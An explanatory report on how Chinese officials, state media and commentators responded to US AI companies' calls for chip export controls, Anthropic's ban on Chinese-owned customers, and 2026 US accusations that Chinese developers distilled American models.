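# Chinese responses to US AI companies' calls for chip controls and bans on Chinese models

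## What the US companies asked for, and the reasons they gave

In 2025 the US AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI pressed their government to keep advanced computing chips out of China. OpenAI also proposed bans on certain Chinese equipment and AI models, and in September Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Both companies mainly cited national security. Chinese officials, state media, technology writers, scholars and engineers responded, and many of them thought the American firms were protecting a market. The dispute continued into 2026, when it turned to US accusations that Chinese developers were copying American models and to possible bans on Chinese models that anyone can download.

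OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, makes a competitor, Claude, and presents itself as a company focused on AI safety. Both earn money mainly by selling access to models they do not give away.

### DeepSeek and the basic terms

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok rated the two models as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value. Much of the alarm came from the $5.576 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave as the cost of training V3. That figure is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip at an assumed rent of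 $2 an hour.

US export controls forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a license for it. The controls discussed here cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips running together for weeks (DeepSeek used 2,048 for V3), and running the model for millions of users takes many more. A country that cannot buy the best chips must make its own or get by with fewer and worse ones.

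DeepSeek offers models like R1 in two ways. Its phone app is a hosted service, which sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, so the company sees the data. The models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, or "weights", and run them on machines DeepSeek cannot access. In *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, Stoyanovich (2025) noted that the app had risen to the top of Apple's US store and that developers could also get V3 and R1 through Microsoft's Azure and GitHub. Worries about user data going to China apply fully to the app, but much less, or not at all, to a copy of the weights in an American data centre, where the worry has to be about what the model itself might do.

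### Amodei's case for chip controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the excitement over R1 on 29 January 2025 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's success had not undermined the controls and had made them more important.

Amodei begins by arguing that models improve smoothly as companies spend more on training. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He adds that engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If one of these improvements doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. In 2020, his team estimated that better algorithms alone multiplied efficiency by about 1.68 a year. By 2025, he guessed that the overall rate was about 4.

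Amodei says cheaper training does not reduce the need for chips, because the quality of AI is not fixed. A company that learns to do twice as much with its $10 million will spend the same sum or more on a smarter model, since the smarter model is worth so much more. He writes as an industry insider and gives no series of spending figures to support this claim, but the rest of his case depends on it. If savings did reduce the demand for chips, a country short of chips could wait for costs to fall.

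He then applied this trend to DeepSeek. If costs fall fourfold each year, a model at the start of 2025 should cost a quarter to a third as much as an equally good American model from a year before. He judged V3 somewhat worse than the American models, by a factor of about two, so it could have cost an eighth as much as they did and still been on trend. He added that the American models had not cost billions each, and disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took "a few $10M's" to train. He concluded that DeepSeek had used real engineering innovation to roughly match US models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money, and that the new development was a Chinese company reaching the next point on the curve first.

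R1 impressed Amodei less than V3. It added to V3 a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. The method was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short time several companies could produce good reasoning models. Amodei expected this to end as spending rose. He also distinguished the cost of one training run from the company's total spending. According to press reports he could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US developers had.

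Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be what he called bipolar. He did not expect that balance to hold, because China might put more of its talent and capital into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China could not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies holding such models. He thought it possible that this temporary lead would become a lasting one, since AI systems can help build better AI systems. He believed the outcome would depend mostly on whether the US enforced its chip controls well.

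Amodei also responded to the objection that DeepSeek had obtained chips despite the controls. As he understood it, the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, because a billion dollars of trade can be hidden much more easily than a hundred billion. He thought DeepSeek's reported stock was consistent with this. It included H100s, which the controls had always covered and which must have been smuggled if DeepSeek had any; H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023; and H20s, which were still legal to sell there. The H20 is weaker than the others for training but better at "sampling", or producing text from an existing model. Amodei wrote that the US should ban H20 sales to China too.

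He wrote that the controls are "not a way to duck the competition between the US and China", since companies in democracies would still need to build better models. He did not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries, and they seemed to him "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He objected instead to the government they answer to, which he described as authoritarian, aggressive abroad and guilty of human rights violations. In a footnote he added that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that China too should have the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

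This argument is about states and doesn't depend on how Anthropic fares. But in the unipolar world, only companies in the US and allied countries would sell the most powerful models, and Anthropic would be one of them. Amodei said at the start that he would not focus on whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his own, so he never discussed how much of the benefit of the controls would go to such companies.

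Amodei had already asked for stronger controls on 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1 came out, in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) complained that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import the best US chips. They wanted such countries to meet verifiable security standards and promise not to help Chinese AI, and they wanted the US to track exported hardware and keep the largest data centres at home or with its closest partners. They did not name DeepSeek or the H20. R1 therefore cannot have prompted the demand, though it may well have sharpened it. V3 cannot be ruled out in the same way, because it was already out by then and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had certainly taken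 notice of it.

### What OpenAI proposed to ban

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for an "AI Action Plan". OpenAI sent a 15-page response, dated 13 March and signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. The response covers state laws, copyright, power lines, government purchasing and China, and mentions DeepSeek under several of these topics.

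Lehane (2025) called R1 at best on par with several American models and treated it as a gauge of how narrow the US lead had become. He also raised security concerns, describing DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He wrote that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that the company uses such data to train more capable systems for the Chinese Communist Party. He considered its models risky to build on "in critical infrastructure and other high-risk use cases" because the Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them to cause harm. He also said the models were more willing than others to explain identity fraud and the theft of intellectual property.

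Lehane twice compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. The first comparison was about hidden risk in systems a country depends on. In the second, he predicted that Beijing would spread DeepSeek's models as it had spread Huawei's equipment, by pressing countries that need AI tools and money for infrastructure.

The strongest version of the case does not depend on anyone at DeepSeek meaning harm. If a government can lawfully order a company to alter its product and keep the change secret, a power grid or hospital that relies on the product takes on a risk that the company's assurances cannot remove. Lehane's claim that DeepSeek is already "state-controlled" goes further, and he gave no ownership record or subsidy figure to support it.

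His proposals build on a rule that the Biden administration had published in January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. By the summary in Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few restrictions on buying AI chips, most other countries with some limits, and adversaries such as China with strict controls. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and let many more countries into the first. Two lines on the eighth page of its submission then call for bans:

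- To expand the US share of the market in Tier I countries, American diplomats should coordinate "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips".
- To protect American intellectual property in Tier I data centres, security requirements "could include" a ban on using "PRC-produced equipment", with Huawei's Ascend chips as the example, "and models that violate user privacy" and endanger security, for instance through the theft of intellectual property.

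Only the second line concerns DeepSeek, and its wording is ambiguous. "That violate user privacy" may limit the line to models that do so, or it may describe all Chinese models. It is also unclear whether "PRC-produced" applies to "models". Lehane did not say whether he meant hosted services, downloadable weights or both, though privacy is mainly a problem with hosted services. The line appears in a list of possible conditions for data centres, so it does not set a rule for ordinary users.

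Reporters and critics disagreed about what ban OpenAI had proposed. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, described a suggested global ban on Huawei chips and on Chinese models of the kind described. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of internet policy scholars, understood OpenAI to want Chinese models banned from every Tier I country and called this protectionism presented in democratic terms, so the charge of protectionism did not come only from China. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* described a ban covering governments, militaries and intelligence services. The submission gives little support for TechRadar's version, because its line about military and intelligence services concerns those of China and other Tier III countries. Its wording best fits a narrower proposal, in which data centres in allied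 countries that want American technology would have to exclude Chinese chips and at least some Chinese models. Even that would have a wide effect, because most businesses would run an open-weight model in a cloud data centre, and OpenAI wanted more countries in Tier I.

OpenAI was open about its commercial aims. Lehane described the export strategy as having a "commercial growth lens" and borrowed two terms from sales planning. The "total addressable market" was the whole world apart from China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" part of it was the countries that would prefer to build on democratic AI. He also used competition with China to ask for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. He wrote that if Chinese developers can use whatever data they like and American companies lack that right, "the race for AI is effectively over". A Chinese reader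 looking for a business motive would have found one in OpenAI's own words, although that doesn't show that the security claims are false.

### What Anthropic asked for instead

Anthropic had sent its answer to the same White House office a week earlier, on 6 March, and did not ask for a ban on Chinese models. Most of the China proposals in Anthropic (2025) concerned chips. The company asked the government to control the H20. Although the chip is poor at training, Anthropic said it mattered because reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, requires a model to generate huge amounts of text, which the H20 does very well. Anthropic also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to have to sign agreements with the US before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It asked for more money for the office that enforces the controls, and for a lower threshold for sales without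 a licence. The existing threshold let buyers in the middle tier order up to 1,700 H100s, about $40 million worth, with no review.

Anthropic's submission presented DeepSeek's R1 as a safety problem. The company had tested the model and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malice was plain. Anthropic said R1 was not yet capable enough to be a direct danger to national security, but concluded that the government should be able to test powerful models quickly, "foreign or domestic". It also reported worrying progress in its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* contrasts Anthropic's concern with biosecurity with OpenAI's political and economic warnings. The article adds that neither company addressed the threat that freely available models pose to a business built on selling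 access.

On 30 April 2025 Anthropic returned to the three-tier rule, repeating its requests on the licence threshold and enforcement and suggesting that middle-tier countries with secure data centres could have more chips under agreements with the US. Its central claim was that by 2027, countries left with older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model. It also said that Chinese developers openly called chip restrictions their main constraint and needed two to four times as much power for similar results. This is slightly at odds with Amodei's remark in January that DeepSeek had not been much more short of resources than US companies. They could both be true if DeepSeek was relying on chips it had bought before the rules tightened, as Anthropic now suggested. Anthropic also argued that the solar panel and battery industries had moved overseas, and it wanted the rule to ensure that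 building AI infrastructure "happens in America by American firms".

The US government has since both loosened and tightened its chip controls. The Trump administration rescinded the three-tier rule in May 2025. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025) recounts that it halted sales of the H20 to China in April and let them resume three months later. Anthropic continued to call for strict export controls, describing them as a crucial next step even as it welcomed much of the administration's AI Action Plan. In December, Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the single point to take away concerned access to advanced AI chips. The next month the administration opened the way for case-by-case sales of the H200, a powerful Hopper chip. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia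 sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. By that time Beijing was restricting imports, and some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, a route that Amodei and Pottinger had wanted closed almost two years earlier.

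### The ownership rule

Anthropic could take its third measure without government action. Its terms of service already excluded customers in China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT either. But companies with Chinese parents could still buy Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic banned such purchases on 4 September 2025 in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Bloomberg Law reported the ban the next day in *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

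The rule bars organisations, "regardless of where they operate", if their ownership puts them under the control of a place where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This "includes" any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Because the rule is not limited to majority ownership, Anthropic can also refuse a company in which Chinese owners hold less than half but still have control. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect.

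The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that companies controlled by an authoritarian state can be ordered to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and will find it hard to refuse wherever they are and whatever their staff would prefer. Amodei had reasoned the same way about DeepSeek's researchers. The second was that a subsidiary could build applications on Claude that end up serving a hostile army or security service.

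The third reason concerns distillation and competition. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. The technique is common (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use it to build rivals. Anthropic feared that Chinese-owned customers would use Claude to advance their own AI and "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" based in America or in allied countries. It thus named commercial rivalry as one of the harms the rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic would answer that the rivalry matters because of who controls the rivals. Even so, its statement makes it difficult to treat security and market position as separate motives, and it gave Chinese writers a basis for connecting the two.

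The rule barring Chinese-owned entities cost Anthropic money. An executive told the *Financial Times* that it would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure repeated in Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The loss counts against the view that Anthropic was interested only in this year's sales, but it is consistent with other commercial motives, such as worry about future competitors.

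Enforcement has been uneven. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that in July 2026 the *Financial Times* found that the payments group Ant had given staff Claude accounts through its Singapore entity and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. This broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly no US or Chinese law. Anthropic said it was improving its detection, and described itself as the only leading AI developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China. An updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), it again bases access to Claude on both the user's location and the company's ownership.

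### Who speaks in the Chinese debate

Only some of those who replied in China speak for the government. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Ministry of Commerce do, but their spokespeople often answer press conference questions with a standing formula that reveals the general line and little about what Beijing will do next. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and the state news agency Xinhua stay close to that line, especially in their formal commentaries. *Global Times*, a tabloid from the *People's Daily* group, is more combative, and its opinion pieces are weak evidence of policy. Commercial technology outlets such as 36Kr and Huxiu depend on readers and advertising. They are censored, like all publishers in China, but their articles are a better guide to what the industry finds believable than to what officials intend. Scholars at university centres write under their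 own names. Some advise ministries, and outsiders can seldom tell whether an article reflects that advice or only the author's view. Engineers and researchers speak for themselves, sometimes with an employer's interests in mind. Under censorship, a Chinese writer risks little by attacking an American company and far more by defending its case against the Chinese government, so the published debate probably understates disagreement among all these groups.

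## The Chinese government's answer: national security stretched to cover trade

Chinese officials began publicly defending DeepSeek in early February 2025, as other governments were blocking its app. *China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong Briefs the Press* (2025) records a briefing on 3 February at which a journalist asked Fu about DeepSeek and US–Chinese cooperation on AI. Fu replied that containing a country's technology does not work. "We don't need more bans," he said, according to Global Times, which took the quotation from state television. China Daily (2025) gave a longer version, "not more bans, more restrictions, or more closures". Fu also asked how many more there would be after Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek.

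Three days later a reporter from the South Korean agency Yonhap asked China's Foreign Ministry about South Korean departments that had blocked DeepSeek, and about similar moves in Italy, Australia, India, the US and Japan. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025*, Guo said the Chinese government had never told firms or individuals to gather or keep data "against laws" and never would. He objected to governments that "overstretch the concept of national security" or politicize trade and technology, and promised to protect the lawful rights of Chinese companies.

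Only Guo's remark about data addresses the security worry, and it leaves out the hardest part, which is what Chinese law itself requires. A month later, OpenAI complained that the law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data. If that is right, Beijing could demand the data without breaking Guo's promise.

On 10 February, when DeepSeek came up again, Guo added that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and took AI safety and security seriously, according to *China stands ready to enhance exchange and cooperation on AI* (2025) by the state broadcaster CGTN. His colleague Mao Ning gave nearly the same answer twice in March. On 10 March she was responding to news that the Trump administration might keep DeepSeek off government devices, as Mo (2025) reported in *China vows to safeguard companies amid potential DeepSeek ban*. On 18 March Reuters asked about a Commerce Department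 ban of that kind. "China opposes overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and tech issues," Mao said, adding only that Beijing would defend Chinese enterprises. OpenAI had made its submission to the White House five days earlier, but according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2025*, no reporter asked about it and Mao did not raise it.

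### What the formula means

In standard Chinese official usage, "politicising" trade or technology means settling commercial questions on political grounds, "instrumentalising" it means making it a tool for some other purpose, and "weaponising" it means using it to hurt a rival. "Overstretching national security", which Chinese scholars also call "pan-securitization", means treating ordinary trade and technology as security threats.

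Officials use these phrases about much more than AI. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, from October 2025, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used "overstretch" about additions to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. In July 2026, it used all three verbs in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Department of War*, about a US list of Chinese research institutions.

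The serious argument in the formula is that states have security interests but should not use them to justify measures that go well beyond them. Keeping DeepSeek's app off officials' phones needs a quite different justification from keeping the company's downloaded weights out of every allied data centre, and a government that cites only "national security" for both has justified neither. But the spokespeople never said where the line should be. They used the formula even about government devices, where a restriction is easiest to justify, so it doesn't show which restrictions Beijing would accept.

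### A mild reply to Anthropic

Beijing first had a chance to answer one of the companies on 5 September 2025, when the French agency AFP asked for comment the day after Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled customers. "I'm not familiar with the specifics," Guo said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*. He added that China opposes politicising trade and technology and "using them as a weapon and a tool", and that this does no one good.

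This answer was milder than those about DeepSeek. Guo did not mention overstretched national security or promise to defend Chinese companies. Earlier in the same briefing, he had also said he did not know the specifics of tariffs Mexico was considering, but he still opposed "protectionism in any form", a charge he did not make about Anthropic.

The Commerce Ministry was much harsher about a similar rule from the US government. That month the US extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a company on the list, a test close to Anthropic's. Xinhua's *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025) reported that on 29 September the ministry told Washington to correct its "wrongdoing" immediately and accused it of overstretching national security. The stakes may partly explain the difference, since the US rule had the force of law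 and Anthropic was only one supplier. CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* cited Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, who thought the immediate commercial effect of Anthropic's rule might be modest because the groups concerned had been choosing Chinese AI anyway.

In 2025, officials mostly answered the US government, rarely the companies. Commentators made most of the claims about protected markets, and they also often blamed politicians. In Global Times' *Containment of China tech will be futile, expert says* (2025), the technology commentator Liu Dingding called the security arguments "mere pretexts" and said DeepSeek had upset an order run by vested interests. Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, said the US cared more about preserving its "hegemony and monopolies" than about public access to new technology.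 The newspaper ran these views alongside remarks by Guo and Fu that did not mention monopolies.

State media did use the word "protectionism" about chips. On 16 June 2025, a People's Daily Online (2025) commentary called US pressure on other countries to stop using Huawei's Ascend chips "another step of economic bullying and protectionism". Its strongest argument was that the US, by telling these countries what to buy, was extending its domestic rules to the world market and taking away their right to choose their own path in AI. The commentary also argued that controls had failed, since Chinese chip exports had grown from 559.1 billion yuan in 2018 to more than 1.1 trillion in 2024. Those figures cover chips of every kind, so they are weak evidence about advanced AI chips.

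The commentary criticized the US government and counted Nvidia among the victims, with a $5.5 billion loss from restrictions on the H20. That does not suggest a policy written to benefit American companies in general. The commentary did not mention that OpenAI had asked for global bans on Huawei chips three months earlier. It was written by a commentator for several state outlets, so it is weaker evidence of policy than a ministry's statement.

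### The Commerce Ministry's statement of 27 July 2026

The dispute escalated after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened financial sanctions or Entity List placement for companies that did this, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of 'AI hegemonism' and threatens countermeasures*.

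The Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July and published an English version, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also translated the reply, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

The ministry said the accusations lacked a factual basis. It pointed out that Chinese models had come out very soon after American frontier models and that some were ahead in certain capabilities, implying that developers had no time to copy and could not have got ahead by copying. But the ministry gave no dates, and a developer could also train on the answers of an earlier American model. A model might also learn some skills from Claude and surpass it in others. The ministry's two facts do make it unlikely that Chinese developers only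 copy, but Kratsios's charge could be true even if Moonshot also did a lot of original work. The American evidence had gaps too. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had independently audited Anthropic's count of the traffic it attributed to Moonshot.

CSET's introduction notes that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that it is widespread in both countries. These claims seem to contradict each other, but they can be reconciled if the ministry meant that Chinese companies use distillation without relying on it. In CSET's translation, the ministry objects to the charge that Chinese companies were "relying on" distillation, but the ministry's own English version lacks that qualifier.

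The ministry cited no law and did not explain its claim of no legal basis. It may have meant that distillation is at most a breach of a company's terms of service. That would not prevent sanctions, because US officials can put a company on the Entity List without first determining whether it copied anything. The ministry's complaint would have been stronger if it had criticized this procedure, under which a company can lose access to American chips because of an allegation.

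The ministry alleged a double standard, saying "it is understood" that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them. It also did not address the difference in permission. Many Chinese models are open-weight and their developers invite others to build on them, while American companies say that distilling their models breaks their terms. To show a double standard, the ministry would have to explain why this difference doesn't matter.

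The ministry called the US conduct a typical form of "AI hegemonism", or in CSET's version "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". In Chinese diplomacy, "hegemonism" means a powerful state using its strength to dictate to others, so the accusation is against the US government. The ministry did not name Anthropic, whose complaints had started the affair. The American companies it mentioned supported its position. Nearly 200 startups wanted to keep access to Chinese models, and some multinationals called distillation a common technique.

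The ministry threatened "all necessary measures", but only against actions that cause "substantive harm" to China, and did not say what the measures would be. It ended by asking the US to carry out what the two countries' leaders had agreed and to talk more about AI. Washington had not yet put any company on the Entity List for distillation, so both governments could still de-escalate.

### The charge of monopoly becomes official

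On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Mao Ning replied for the Foreign Ministry the next day, urging the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to technological self-reliance (Associated Press, 2026). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, objected that she answered none of the specific allegations, including those about each company and how they had routed their requests. Chen and Li (2026), in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. Both complaints have some merit, since an allegation can be detailed and still lack public proof.

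The Commerce Ministry's reply, also on 9 September, went much further. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026) accused the US of pursuing "an industry monopoly" under the pretext of fighting distillation. The ministry said Washington was using its security agencies in a way that amounted to "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security". It also said some US AI firms abused their competitive position by putting unfair terms such as "broad geographic restrictions" into their user agreements, and it suspected that the accusations were meant to lend those terms official support. The Chinese for "unfair terms" is *bawang tiaokuan*, literally "overlord clauses", a familiar phrase for conditions that a stronger party imposes on its customers.

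The ministry again named no company, but the description closely fits Anthropic's rule. A year after Guo said he didn't know the specifics, a ministry was using the commentators' argument that security claims serve particular firms. It offered little proof of that motive and itself used the word "suspicions". Agencies that sincerely believed distillation was dangerous would have supported the companies' terms in much the same way.

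The criticism of the companies reached fewer readers abroad. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agency's English summary, kept the charge of a US monopoly on computing power, the offer of talks and the threat of countermeasures. It left out the references to the user agreements and to "certain companies and capital".

The Foreign Ministry did not use the new argument when it next had the chance. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and asked the US to keep restricting chips. Asked about it two days later, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). This time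 he was responding to the head of an American company, but he did not accuse Anthropic of protecting its market. He may have held back because Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September and were expected to discuss AI governance.

### China's own restrictions

The main objection to Beijing's complaint is that China also restricts AI on security grounds, and takes a very broad view of what needs controlling. Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling information was a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. A government that controls what chatbots may tell the public is badly placed to accuse others of stretching security too far. Cook, the lawyer quoted by CGTN, said that American AI providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market. Chinese rules are only part of the reason American services are absent, however, because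 OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer theirs in China.

Beijing then proposed export controls of its own. In July 2026 the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that the Commerce Ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about them. Officials also asked the industry whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports.

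The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, noted that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The controls would cover restricted models deployed abroad but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would also exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

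The Commerce Ministry said the measures would strengthen security, prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ministry also described the revision as routine, lawful and aimed at no particular country. The trade scholar Cui Fan told the newspaper that the US, the EU, Japan and others all manage technology exports. The US had done so in June, when it temporarily barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models. China had defended its rare earth controls in much the same way in October 2025. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* calls those controls "legitimate" and cites the materials' military uses, an argument American officials could also make about advanced chips.

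Chinese defenders of the draft also gave economic reasons. Cui said the catalogue protects the country's "economic and technological rights and interests" and keeps others from "cherry-picking" its best work. The draft would ban exports of some technology for perovskite solar cells, a field that Global Times itself says Chinese companies lead. An unnamed solar executive told the newspaper that the approach opens up mature technology while guarding the most advanced. In an earlier revision, in July 2025, China added battery technologies to the catalogue. CSET, in the introduction to its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), took this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. This seems little different from the mixture of trade and security that Beijing objects to in Washington.

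Beijing can still reasonably reply that the draft limits what Chinese companies may send abroad and leaves other countries free to buy American models, whereas the US has pressed other countries not to use Huawei's chips. The exemption for public technology also protects the open-weight models already in use around the world. China's conduct doesn't prove the American security claims either, since both governments may be stretching the meaning of national security. The draft therefore does little to weaken China's complaint about US pressure on other countries or its demand for evidence against particular Chinese companies. It does much more to weaken the general complaint about politicised technology, because Beijing now proposes to control exports of its own best AI in the name of national security.

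## The commercial reading: companies protecting their market

Chinese commentators were accusing American AI companies of protecting their business long before the Commerce Ministry made the same accusation in September 2026. They meant different things by it. Some thought Anthropic feared a cheaper rival, some that it wanted attention, and others that it was courting the US government. Writers often combine these motives, although they are not always compatible. For example, a rule that has no effect on Chinese companies may be good publicity, but it cannot protect a market from them.

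### Fear of a cheaper rival

The fullest early version of this reading is an essay written soon after Amodei's article of 29 January 2025. GenAI Assembling, which *Our story* describes as a San Francisco Bay Area community of AI builders and investors, published *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, a fluent English translation of the first half. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency site, published *Why Anthropic CEO is hostile to DeepSeek and Chinese AI*, a rougher translation that includes a second half about Washington and credits JinseFinance, a Chinese outlet that also covers cryptocurrency. The author and place of first publication are unknown, so it is hard to say how widely Chinese readers shared the essay's view. The essayist claimed that many Chinese AI practitioners had lost their basic respect for Amodei overnight, but named none of them.

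The essay's argument starts from Anthropic's weak position that January, when OpenAI had o1 and DeepSeek had R1 but Anthropic had not released a reasoning model. Amodei had played down the need for one, arguing that a strong general model mattered more and could do the reasoning itself. He had also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. The essayist wrote that R1 had shown a model could learn to think at length without such ratings.

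The essayist also pointed to price, calling Claude's programming interface (through which other companies pay to use the model in their software) the most expensive in the world and DeepSeek's one of the cheapest. The essayist expected that when Anthropic released its next model, customers would ask what it had cost to train and why they should pay so much for it. Anthropic also believed more firmly than OpenAI in improving models by adding computing power, while DeepSeek relied on better engineering. The essayist saw this as close to a life-or-death contest between two ways of building AI, and concluded that Amodei had to talk down R1 before his own model came out.

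Bi Qi, chief scientist at China Telecom, later explained the economics behind this worry more clearly in a July 2025 Global Times article by Yang and Ren, *“中企压力”之下,OpenAI又陷内斗漩涡?* ("Is OpenAI, under pressure from Chinese companies, caught up in infighting again?"). Bi thought American companies were well ahead in technology. He said a leader tends to copy Apple, keeping its product closed and holding customers with a better experience. A challenger does better to copy Google's Android and give its product away, which can hurt the leader even while the leader's technology remains superior. R1 was a severe case because its price was about a twenty-seventh of o1's, according to Lovely's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*, and its public weights allowed any cloud company to offer it. The price gap shows why a company that depended on selling access might have been frightened,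 although Lovely's comparison is with OpenAI and so does not confirm that Claude was the most expensive model on sale.

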